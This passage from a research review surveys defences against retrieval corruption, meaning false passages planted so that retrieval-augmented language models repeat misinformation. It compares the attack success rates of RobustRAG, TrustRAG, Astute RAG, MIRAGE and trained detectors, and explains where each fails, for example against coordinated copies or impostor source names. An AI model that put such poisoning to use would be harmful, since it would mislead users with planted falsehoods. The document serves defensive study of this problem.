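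| Model | No documents | Clean passages | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |

Clean passages raised the score by 2 to 12 points, but when half the passages were false, the score fell by 16 to 27 points. On questions that models can mostly answer from memory, retrieval can therefore lower the score much more than it raises it. A defence that simply ignores the documents also looks best under these conditions.

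### Answering from one passage at a time

When all the passages share one input, a single planted one can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed, prevents this by separating them:

1. The system puts each passage in its own input with the question and asks the model to answer, or to say "I don't know" if the passage does not help.
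2. It discards the "I don't know" replies and extracts the keywords from the others. It counts each keyword once per reply, so that a planted passage cannot gain influence by repeating itself.
3. It keeps the keywords that occur in enough replies. In the tests the threshold was three replies, or a fifth of the replies if that was fewer.
4. It gives the model the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and asks for the final answer.

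Counting keywords lets the system treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. It loses too much information in long answers, so Xiang and colleagues propose a second method for those. The model predicts the next word separately from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities for each word. Since no probability exceeds 1, each planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

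Separation gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. In a simple version, the system takes a plain vote over ten passages, six of which state the true answer and four of which state none. The attacker replaces some of them with planted passages that all give the same wrong answer. In the worst case, the replaced passages are ones that stated the true answer.

- If the attacker replaces two, the truth wins by 4 votes to 2.
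- If the attacker replaces three, the vote is tied at 3 to 3.

In general, if *t* passages state the truth and the attacker replaces *k* of them, the correct answer gets *t* − *k* votes and the attacker's answer gets *k*, so the correct answer wins as long as *k* is less than half of *t*. The wording of a planted passage can't change this, because the passage affects only the reply to its own input. Honest mistakes lower the limit. If two of the four silent passages had made the same error, the attacker could have planted the same wrong answer, and replacing two true passages would have tied the vote at 4 each.

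Xiang and colleagues calculated how often the guarantee holds when one of ten Google results is planted. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, Mistral-7B was guaranteed to answer 71 per cent correctly whatever the planted passage contained. For short free-text answers, the guaranteed share was between 26 and 38 per cent, depending on the model, the questions and the method. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. When the news questions required free-text answers, the planted misinformation succeeded 80 per cent of the time against plain Mistral and 15 per cent against the keyword method, which still answered 72 per cent correctly. The guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

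A vote also fails when one true source is outnumbered by copies of a false one, which is common on the web. With eight false copies, the false claim wins by 8 to 1, although seven of the eight add no independent evidence. Retrieving more passages makes this worse if the search finds more copies. Even a perfect filter for copies would leave one source against one, and the decision would then depend on which is more reliable.

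Xiang and colleagues exclude this case because, they argue, if planted passages outnumber useful ones, even a human could not find the answer from the passages alone. They also do not use a passage's rank or date, because an attacker can fake both. Their reasoning is reasonable for anonymous text but less convincing when the one true source is the official record and the eight others are blogs, since a careful reader would rely on the record.

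### Removing passages that resemble each other

Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, tries to remove planted passages before the model answers. An attacker who writes several passages giving the same wrong answer to a question tends to produce very similar texts. TrustRAG turns each passage into a vector and uses a standard clustering method to split the set into two groups. If the vectors in one group are unusually close together, the system drops that group unless its passages share few word sequences. This exception is meant to avoid dropping genuine passages that happen to be grouped with a planted one.

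The model then generates text about the question from memory, sorts this text and the remaining passages into consistent groups, and discards conflicting or irrelevant information. Finally, it chooses between the answer from memory and the answer from the documents.

Clustering needs at least two planted passages to find a cluster. On the Natural Questions test, clustering alone cut the attack success rate from 93 to 2 per cent when the attacker planted two of the five passages, but only from 73 to 50 per cent when the attacker planted one. With the second stage added, the rate was between 1 and 9 per cent however many passages the attacker planted. Zhou and colleagues also tested planted passages that varied in style and argument, and found success rates of at most 9 per cent with another model, Mistral Nemo.

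Some of these results look doubtful. When all the passages were planted, the complete system answered 67 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but the same model scored only 38 per cent without documents. The model's memory was the only source free of planted text, so it is hard to see where the additional correct answers came from. One table also gives identical figures for two different defences on two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error.

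*SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses a similar filter, which removes documents that lie too close to the centre of their cluster. Both defences assume that false passages resemble each other more than true ones do. This fits an attacker who generates several versions of one text, but accurate pages can also be similar, as when ten newspapers print the same news agency report. A filter that removes tight clusters could remove those accurate pages and keep a single false one.

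### Adding the model's memory as a witness

Astute RAG first has the model write a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to offer. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or from outside. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones. It then drafts an answer for each group and picks the one it considers most reliable, taking into account the kind of source and how many sources agree.

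Wang, Wan and colleagues justify this with a measurement on ordinary Google results, without planted passages. The answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave with and without documents conflicted on 19.2 per cent of the questions. The answer without documents was right in 47.4 per cent of these conflicts and the answer with documents in 52.6 per cent, so always trusting the same one would be wrong in about half of them.

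In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, Astute RAG held the attack success rate to 11 per cent when one passage in five was planted and 29 per cent when all were. RobustRAG, whose keyword form consults the model's memory only at the last step, had rates of 27 and 83 per cent. The comparison favours defences that use memory, because the model knew 70 per cent of the answers. On the recent-news questions in Xiang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 knew only 2 per cent of the answers, so a defence that falls back on memory would have almost nothing to use. RobustRAG with the same model answered 64 per cent correctly under attack.

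### Debate between copies of the model

MADAM-RAG, the defence that Wang, Prasad and colleagues propose with RAMDocs, also starts with one passage per input, but it replaces the vote with a discussion. Each copy of the model answers the question from its one document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines all the replies into one answer with an explanation. The first copies then receive this answer and explanation and may revise their own answers. The process ends when none of them changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the aggregator's last answer is final.

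In the Michael Jordan example, the copy with the player's passage and the copy with the professor's can both keep their answers, because the summary explains that these are two people. The copy with the year 1998 has no such explanation. This is an advantage over a vote, which would have to drop one of the valid years or keep the false one.

The gains were large on some tests and small on RAMDocs itself:

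| Llama 3.3 70B | False passages, one right answer (FaithEval) | Several right answers (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant passages (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| All passages together | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |

A debate can only help if the false side argues worse than the true side. The copy that holds a false page has no other evidence to reveal the error, and a well-written false page gives it as much material to argue from as a true page would. The method also needs many more model calls than plain RAG, which makes one. With six documents and three rounds, it can make 18 calls for the documents and three for the aggregator.

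### Scoring facts instead of documents

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts because a false document can contain true sentences and some questions need facts from several documents. One of its test questions asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon was allowed to use after a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. Finding the answer, Donald Duck, requires one passage about Harris and another about the character. A planted document contains the false claim that the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

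1. A model breaks every document into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934".
2. A second model gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. It judges from its own memory whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is right.
3. For each step of the reasoning, the system ranks the triples by a weighted sum of relevance and credibility. The best balance in tuning was 0.4 for relevance and 0.6 for credibility.
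4. A third model picks the next triple from the top of the ranking or decides that it has enough. The system keeps several chains of triples at a time and drops the least probable ones.
5. The model that writes the answer sees only the finished chains, or in a second variant the documents from which they came.

The headline results come from what Jiang and colleagues call the ideal setting, in which they assign the credibility scores themselves, giving every Wikipedia document a 10 and every planted document a 1. The system is therefore told in advance which documents are false. When a model had to work out the scores, much of the advantage disappeared. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly the right answer on HotpotQA with one planted document per question.

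| Method | Ideal scores | Scores from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores written into the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| ReliableRAG, facts only | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, with source documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Plain RAG scored 19.3 per cent with the planted document and 49.9 per cent without it. With realistic scores, the method using triples and chains beat a prompt that only gave each document's score, by 1.8 points on this set of questions and by 4.2 and 6.5 points on the other two.

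The scorer is the weak point. Given a Wikipedia document and a planted one, it ranked the Wikipedia document higher with a probability of 0.86, where 0.5 would be guessing. For single triples the figure was 0.67. This is lower partly because planted documents also contain true facts, so it does not simply mean worse judgement. The results may also not hold for other planted documents, because GLM-4-Flash both wrote and scored these. Since the scorer judges from memory, it is likely to give a low score to any true fact newer than its training data, such as Spain's victory in 2026.

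### Checking whether the passages agree at all

Eletter and colleagues' defence, also called MIRAGE, can reject the whole set of passages. It treats each sentence as a claim and pairs up claims from different passages that share many words. A small program trained to compare sentences classifies whether one claim in a pair supports or contradicts the other. The system also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. It then scores each claim, mainly by how many others support it and to a lesser degree by the website's quality and search rank. Finally, it removes claims that clash with the rest.

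The remaining claims and links must then pass a check. If too many of the links are contradictions, or if the claims come from too few different websites, the model answers from memory without seeing the passages. Otherwise it receives the list of surviving claims and an instruction to add nothing unverified. The share of questions that passed the check was 87.2 per cent with clean passages, 48.6 per cent with half the passages false, and zero with only false passages.

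Eletter and colleagues ran the other defences on the same long-answer questions. The scores are for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four sets.

| Method | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Plain RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| MADAM-RAG | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

None of the four earlier defences did as well as a model with no documents. Most of them were designed for short answers and fewer false passages, so the test puts them at a disadvantage. RobustRAG needs the useful, accurate passages to outnumber the false ones. TrustRAG's filter probably had little to detect, because each false passage was a light edit of a different web page, not one of several versions of the same text.

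MIRAGE benefited from the way the researchers made the false passages. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them one by one, so their errors did not match, and a set full of unrelated errors contradicts itself. An attacker who placed one false claim on several websites would produce the few contradictions and many sources that the gate checks for. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy to their system. Voting fails in the same case, when one true source is up against eight copies of a false claim.

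### What the defences cost on clean questions

Most questions people ask do not involve an attack, so a defence that makes ordinary answers worse may do more harm than it prevents. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy with GPT-4o and no planted passages. MS MARCO is a set of questions from a web search engine.

| Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 64% | 76% | 80% |
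| Plain RAG | 82% | 76% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 54% | 45% | 56% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| TrustRAG | 84% | 84% | 89% |

RobustRAG with clean documents did worse than GPT-4o with no documents. This was to be expected on HotpotQA, because a method that reads each passage alone cannot combine facts from two of them, and Xiang and colleagues list such questions as future work. The loss on Natural Questions is more surprising, because Llama 2 lost only one point on that set in Xiang and colleagues' own tests, from 57 to 56 per cent. Over-abstention may explain the difference. RobustRAG instructs the model to answer "I don't know" when a passage does not help, and most passages do not contain the answer, so a cautious model may decline so often that too few keywords survive. Wang, Wan and colleagues saw frequent refusals when they ran RobustRAG with Gemini.

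Attack success rates do not reflect this drawback. Fasolino's model declined every question when the passages were off the subject, so it would have scored perfectly against any attack that could only add irrelevant text. MIRAGE's gate avoids the problem because the model answers from memory when the gate rejects the passages. The gate wrongly rejected 12.8 per cent of the clean sets, but the average score on clean passages still rose slightly, from 85.3 to 87.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Those rejections would do more harm on questions the model cannot answer from memory.

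The extra calls also take time. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG took about twice as long as plain RAG and RobustRAG 11 to 12 times as long. Xiang and colleagues had reported that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long on their own hardware, arguing that ten short inputs take less time to process than one would expect from their number.

A defence that selects a single answer may also discard true information. The questions in AmbigDocs have several right answers, and its documents include no planted passages. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5 per cent on it when it read all the documents and 15.0 per cent with Astute RAG, which picks one group of passages and drops the others.

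## Studies with real web documents

Researchers, or models they prompted, wrote nearly all the false passages described so far. Real web pages can be out of date, vague, one-sided or about a slightly different question, and few contradict a fact as directly as "London is the capital of Poland". Several groups have therefore run similar tests on existing encyclopedia articles, search results and Reddit posts.

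### True documents and wrong memories

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual experiment by testing cases where the model's memory was wrong and the document was right. They used six sets of questions, each question paired with a passage containing the answer. They asked each model the questions without the passages, kept those where its answer was wrong and contradicted the passage, and asked those again with the passage. The models, which included Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral, date from 2023.

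The models kept their original wrong answers in 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the question set. More often, they misread the documents and switched to another wrong answer. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77.0 per cent of the time, switched to another wrong answer 21.3 per cent of the time and kept its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time.

Kortukov and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B kept its own answer to questions about news 0.8 per cent of the time when a document contradicted it, whereas Longpre and colleagues had reported rates of up to 75 per cent. Kortukov and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of real documents, but the model's own answer was also always wrong in their test. Wrong answers are often weak guesses, which models give up more easily.

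The few failures were more likely when the model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. For example, one passage said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, a model that had answered "Beyoncé" from memory gave the same answer again. When Llama 2 7B kept a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 28 per cent of all conflicts.

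Kortukov and colleagues then tested the effect by adding the wrong answer after the passage, preceded by the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions this raised the share of kept answers from 1.4 to 12.5 per cent. Removing the wrong answer from passages that contained it lowered the share by less than two percentage points. This error could affect the football question from the first section, because any report of the 2026 final mentions Argentina, who lost it.

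The document in these tests always contained the correct answer, so a model that copied whatever it read would have scored perfectly. The results show that 2023 models accepted real corrections, but they do not show that the models could tell a correction from a mistake.

### How often search results disagree

Liu and colleagues measured how often ordinary searches return conflicting answers. They collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 factual questions that other researchers had marked as unambiguous, and paid annotators to note every different answer. About 25 per cent of the questions had at least two answers, 10 per cent had at least three and 3 per cent had at least four. Conflicts occurred for almost 40 per cent of questions beginning with "how" and about 20 per cent of "who" questions.

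Only 29 per cent of the conflicting sets had an answer that at least half of the results supported. A defence that requires an outright majority would therefore find no majority for most of these questions, even without an attacker.

The 25 per cent figure includes more than false pages, because Liu and colleagues counted any difference between answers as a conflict, even where the texts do not strictly contradict each other. The labels are also uncertain, since a single annotator judged each question. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and agreed with the annotator on the correct answer 88 per cent of the time.

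GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Medium, all from 2024, gave exactly the reference answer 9 to 17 percentage points less often on the questions with conflicts than on the others. This gap may arise partly because questions that produce conflicts are harder in other ways.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies, which did little:

- **Training on explanations.** They trained Phi-3 further on about 700 questions, with the sentence each annotator had written to justify the chosen answer. On questions with conflicts, it gave the exact answer 47.3 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent after training on the answers alone. With about 200 such questions in the test, the gain comes to about six answers. On questions without conflicts the gain was larger, from 51.3 to 57.3 per cent, so the explanations probably improved the model's answers in general and not its handling of conflicts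 in particular.
- **Training to spot the wrong passages.** Other researchers had designed this method for planted passages. Here it lowered accuracy on conflicts from 44.4 to 38.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that naturally wrong pages lack the signs of editing that the method relies on.
- **Keeping only trusted sources.** For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered a score based on shared words from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the others. The filter probably removed useful pages along with bad ones.

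### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGuard, a dataset that pairs disputed political claims with real Reddit posts. It contains 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact that the researchers reduced to true or false. For each statement, they searched Reddit and collected up to ten posts, 16,331 in all. GPT-4 then judged each statement from one post at a time. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4's verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. GPT-4 could also label a post unrelated. It did so for 72.5 per cent of the posts, while 11.1 per cent were misleading.

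The table shows the accuracy of five of the eight models.

| Model | No posts | Best-matching post | Five best-matching posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

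All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than without them, although the prompts warned that the posts could be wrong or irrelevant. The most alarming results, in the last column, are the least informative. Those posts were chosen because they had led GPT-4 to a wrong verdict, so low scores there mainly show that other models make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

The columns with ordinary retrieval are a fairer test, and the losses there are mostly small. But the search covered only Reddit, and a web search would probably have found PolitiFact's own article. The models may also have seen some of the verdicts in training, which would raise their scores without posts and leave little room for retrieval to improve them.

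Zeng and colleagues note that misleading posts rarely contain a plain falsehood. In one example, a model treated a statement about 2010 and a post about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as contradictory. Both can be true, so a defence that checks whether each sentence is true would miss this error.

Four people also judged 64 of the statements. Two had doctoral-level expertise in neighbouring fields and stayed accurate with the posts, while the two with little political knowledge did better with the posts than without them. Four people are too few to say much about human readers in general.

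### Questions chosen to produce bad search results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Six researchers wrote the questions over eight months. The hardest 111 are those that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three other models got wrong in every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

With web search, o3 answered 14.4 per cent of the hardest questions and 32.7 per cent of the full set. GPT-5 reached 43.2 and 63.8 per cent, but the researchers added it after publishing the questions and warn that it may have found the dataset online or been trained on it. Five graduate-level researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8 per cent on a sample of 50 questions, and the best got 64 per cent. On the same sample, o3 scored 28 per cent.

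DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 22.4 to 11.0 per cent when Google results were added to its input. The loss came from questions about the past. Accuracy fell from 32.9 to 15.2 per cent on facts that never change, but rose from 0 to 5.4 per cent on questions about events of 2025. Poor pages therefore led the model to abandon correct answers it could give from memory, as in the experiments with a single false document.

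Search results could lower accuracy even without containing wrong answers. R1 lost about 12 points on questions where the results were unhelpful and 11 where they conflicted. SealQA also tests more than the ability to choose between sources. When given only a page that supports the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0 per cent of the questions correctly and R1 49.2 per cent. A low score may therefore reflect hard reasoning, bad search results or both.

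### Do lessons from invented conflicts carry over?

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares real and artificial passages in the same test. Its dataset of real passages, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with passages from a fact-checker's summary and from Google and Bing. Human annotators marked whether each passage supports, refutes or does not settle the claim. The artificial passages came from CounterFact (the one-sentence falsehoods that Ortu and colleagues used to study attention heads) and ConflictQA (the invented passages of Xie and colleagues).

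The researchers scored how far a passage moves a model toward the verdict it supports. They compared the probability the model gives to each of three verdicts (true, false or undecided) with and without the passage, and divided each change by the largest possible change in that direction. A change counts as positive if it agrees with the passage, and the score is the average of the three values.

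Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probability of "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, half of the possible rise. "True" falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which is 57 per cent of the possible fall, and "undecided" stays at 0.1. The score is the average of the three changes, (0.50 + 0.57 + 0) / 3 = 0.36. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, often had negative scores on refuting passages in the artificial sets but rarely on DRUID. Supporting passages also moved the models less on DRUID. The artificial sets thus exaggerated both how strongly the models resist a document and how strongly they follow one.

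Half of the real passages also did not settle the claim either way, whereas artificial passages always do. The real passages conflicted with the model's memory less often too. Llama's verdict from memory contradicted 97.4 per cent of the supporting passages in CounterFact, which are artificial, and 58.1 per cent of those in DRUID, which are real.

Hagström and colleagues conclude that findings about models' internal workings based on artificial datasets may not generalise. DRUID measures only whether a model follows a passage, not whether it should, so it cannot show how well the tested models resist misinformation.

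They also looked for features of a passage that predict whether a model follows it. Length, reading difficulty, references to other sources and overlap with the claim each predicted little. Models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more readily, but such pages also tend to use firm language and address the claim directly, and they may state the verdict. Because these features occur together, comparing existing pages cannot show which of them matters, and the researchers make no claim about causes. Identifying the cause would require changing one feature at a time while keeping the others fixed.

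### Relevance against signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested how models choose between real web pages that disagree. They used GPT-4 to write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and Google to find pages supporting each answer. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer using only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings, counting both orders, in which the model chose the answer the paragraph supported. They tested Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant.

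The researchers had Claude Instant rewrite paragraphs in different ways and compared the effects with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised it substantially. Adding a sentence at the top stating that the text was about the question was enough, although such a sentence provides no evidence and is easy to add to a dishonest page.

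Asking the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were did not help either, because the ratings barely matched the win rates.

Wan and colleagues removed the web address, date and headings from every page, so their result covers signs of credibility within the text but not whether models prefer a health agency to a blog. The questions also have no agreed answers, so a high win rate does not measure accuracy.

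### Preferences among named sources

Models respond to a source's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had strong preferences that largely agreed, while the smallest had weak preferences.

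The researchers then had models choose among three real news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets for each of 3,855 events. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names rather than the articles. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. This controlled test on real articles measures which story a model would select, not which claim it would accept as true.

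Some of these preferences are reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers on health and 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. But preferring a name is useful only if the name is genuine. Models gave similar rankings to different forms of a source's name as long as they looked alike, and Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this. Researchers have since tried some form of this attack on search agents.

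In a further test, the models chose between real Amazon sellers of the same product, and instructions did work. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent when told to prioritise price. Telling a model what to look for is apparently easier than making it disregard a source it favours.

How strongly a model prefers credible sources matters most when one credible source contradicts several less credible ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested source preferences in 13 open models, using invented people and places so that the models could not answer from memory. The models saw two tables that gave different values for the same fact, each attributed to an invented source. They preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

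Repetition reversed the models' preference for the agency's table. When that table was set against two copies of a conflicting one, each from a different social media account, all 13 models favoured the accounts. They did so even when both copies came from the same account, although the second copy added no independent evidence. But when a single copy was attributed to both accounts, the models favoured the agency. They therefore responded to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it.

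Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced its effect but usually did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as it would have without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 79 per cent in one comparison while keeping 72.5 per cent of the original preference. They have not shown that this method works on ordinary prose.

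### Do newer models weigh credibility better?

The best evidence on recent models comes from invented scenarios. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on short stories in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how far the choices moved. A change of 100 points means the model always switched to the source with the better record, and 0 means the record made no difference.

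| Model | Named the source with the better record | Change when the records were swapped | Change when reports had separate origins instead of a shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
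| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could name the better source, but they differed greatly in how much they used that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these cases, but by the formula in the first section, when there are only two possible answers, a source that is right 7 times in 8 has a likelihood ratio of 7 and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. If there is no other reason to prefer either claim, a model that has to pick one should always pick the claim from the source with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did.

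Newer models are not reliably better at using sources' records. GPT-6 Sol used them far more than GPT-5.4 did, but Qwen3.8 ignored them as completely as Qwen3.5 of the same size did. A model that uses one cue well may also neglect another. GPT-5.4 gave little weight to the sources' records but a great deal to whether reports had separate origins. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in this test, although in another comparison separate origins changed its choices by 42.3 points.

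Prompting can sometimes get a model to use a cue it otherwise neglects. For Qwen3.5 27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping the sources' track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. For the 9-billion-parameter version, the effect stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers added. These scenarios state each source's track record outright, but a web page seldom reveals how often its author has been right, so a model reading real pages would have to find that out first.

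## Training models to resist false passages they are given

Some of the smaller models described above barely responded to a better prompt. Retraining, unlike filtering or prompting, changes the model itself. In the studies below, researchers supply the passages, so the model only has to learn which of them to use. Training a model that chooses its own searches is a separate problem. The results depend heavily on how many of the training passages are false and which answer the researchers reward when a passage is false.

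### A detector inside the answering model

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained an answering model to detect altered passages as it read them. The model, FiD, builds on T5. Its encoder separately turns each of five passages into vectors, and its decoder writes a single answer from all the vectors. The researchers altered some of the passages by swapping in random names, as Longpre and colleagues had done. They then added a detector, a one-layer network that uses the encoder's vectors for a passage to estimate whether it was altered.

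Training reduced the sum of three losses, which are numbers that measure error:

- **Answer loss.** This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer after reading all the passages.
- **Detection loss.** This penalises the detector for each passage it labels wrongly. If the detector gives an altered passage a 0.9 chance of being altered, the loss for that passage is 0.1. If it gives a 0.1 chance, the loss is 2.3.
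- **Contrastive loss.** This compares the passages for one question and falls as the altered ones take a larger share of the total detector score. Most passages are genuine, so a detector could otherwise do fairly well by calling everything genuine.

The detector shares the encoder with the answerer, so learning to detect alterations changes the vectors that the decoder reads. The decoder can then learn to give suspicious passages less weight. The detector does not delete any passages.

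| Passages altered | Correct answers, no detector | Correct answers, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

Without any passages, the model answered 14.7 per cent of the questions correctly. The detector barely reduced accuracy on clean passages, but with 35 per cent altered it recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. When a quarter of the passages were altered, 96 per cent of those it flagged were altered, but it found only 65 per cent of the altered ones. GPT-3.5, prompted to do the same task, found 51 per cent of the altered passages, and only 32 per cent of those it flagged were altered.

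Hong and colleagues also added the detector's output to GPT-3.5's prompt. With 35 per cent of passages altered, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 24.2 to 28.6 per cent, still below the 36.8 per cent it reached with no passages.

### Preference pairs from memory and documents

Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, used labels only for answers, whereas a detector needs a label for every passage. They asked a model each question twice, with and without retrieved pages, and kept the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. These pairs of answers teach the model to use the pages when they corrected its answer and to keep its own answer when they made it wrong. They fine-tuned the model on these conflicts, collected new pairs from the tuned model and trained it to prefer the right answer in each.

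The usual method for the last step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable while keeping the model close to a frozen copy of itself. Yan and colleagues argue that this constraint is a problem when a document is in the input. For example, if the model gives the document's answer a probability of 0.9 and the remembered answer 0.001, and training can change each by at most a factor of ten, the document's answer remains more probable, at 0.09 against 0.01.

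They therefore added a term for the pages themselves:

loss = −log σ( β × [ G(better answer) − G(worse answer) ± G(pages) / length of pages ] )

G is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability under the model in training to the probability under the frozen copy. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the restraint. The sign is plus when the answer from the pages was right and minus when the answer from memory was right. The model learns to assign a higher probability to the pages' text when the pages help and a lower one when they mislead.

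In a test on PopQA where every retrieved passage was wrong, Llama 2 7B answered 18.6 per cent of the questions correctly before training, 19.3 per cent after DPO and 23.5 per cent after RPO. Accuracy on PopQA also rose with ordinary search results, from 48.8 to 55.8 per cent. The gain on false passages is small, perhaps because RPO's extra term depends on how predictable the retrieved text is. A fluent false page about the right subject may be as predictable as a true one, so the term is probably better at rejecting irrelevant pages than false ones.

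### Reinforcement learning that rewards memory

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Training can only strengthen answers the model produces. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that this training amplifies reasoning behaviours the base model already shows. If a model copies the false document in every attempt, they all get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce.

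Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, solved this by supplying the missing attempt. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses three kinds of attempt for each question:

1. The model answers from memory, without passages.
2. The model answers with passages.
3. The program takes an answer from step 1 and scores it as if the model had written it with the passages in view.

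The program then compares attempts 2 and 3. If the remembered answer was right and the passages led the model to a wrong one, training makes the remembered answer more likely even when the passages are present. Passages usually help, so remembered answers lose most comparisons, and ordinary training would soon eliminate them. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for losing. In one run, the multiplier for this penalty fell to 0.01 within eight training steps.

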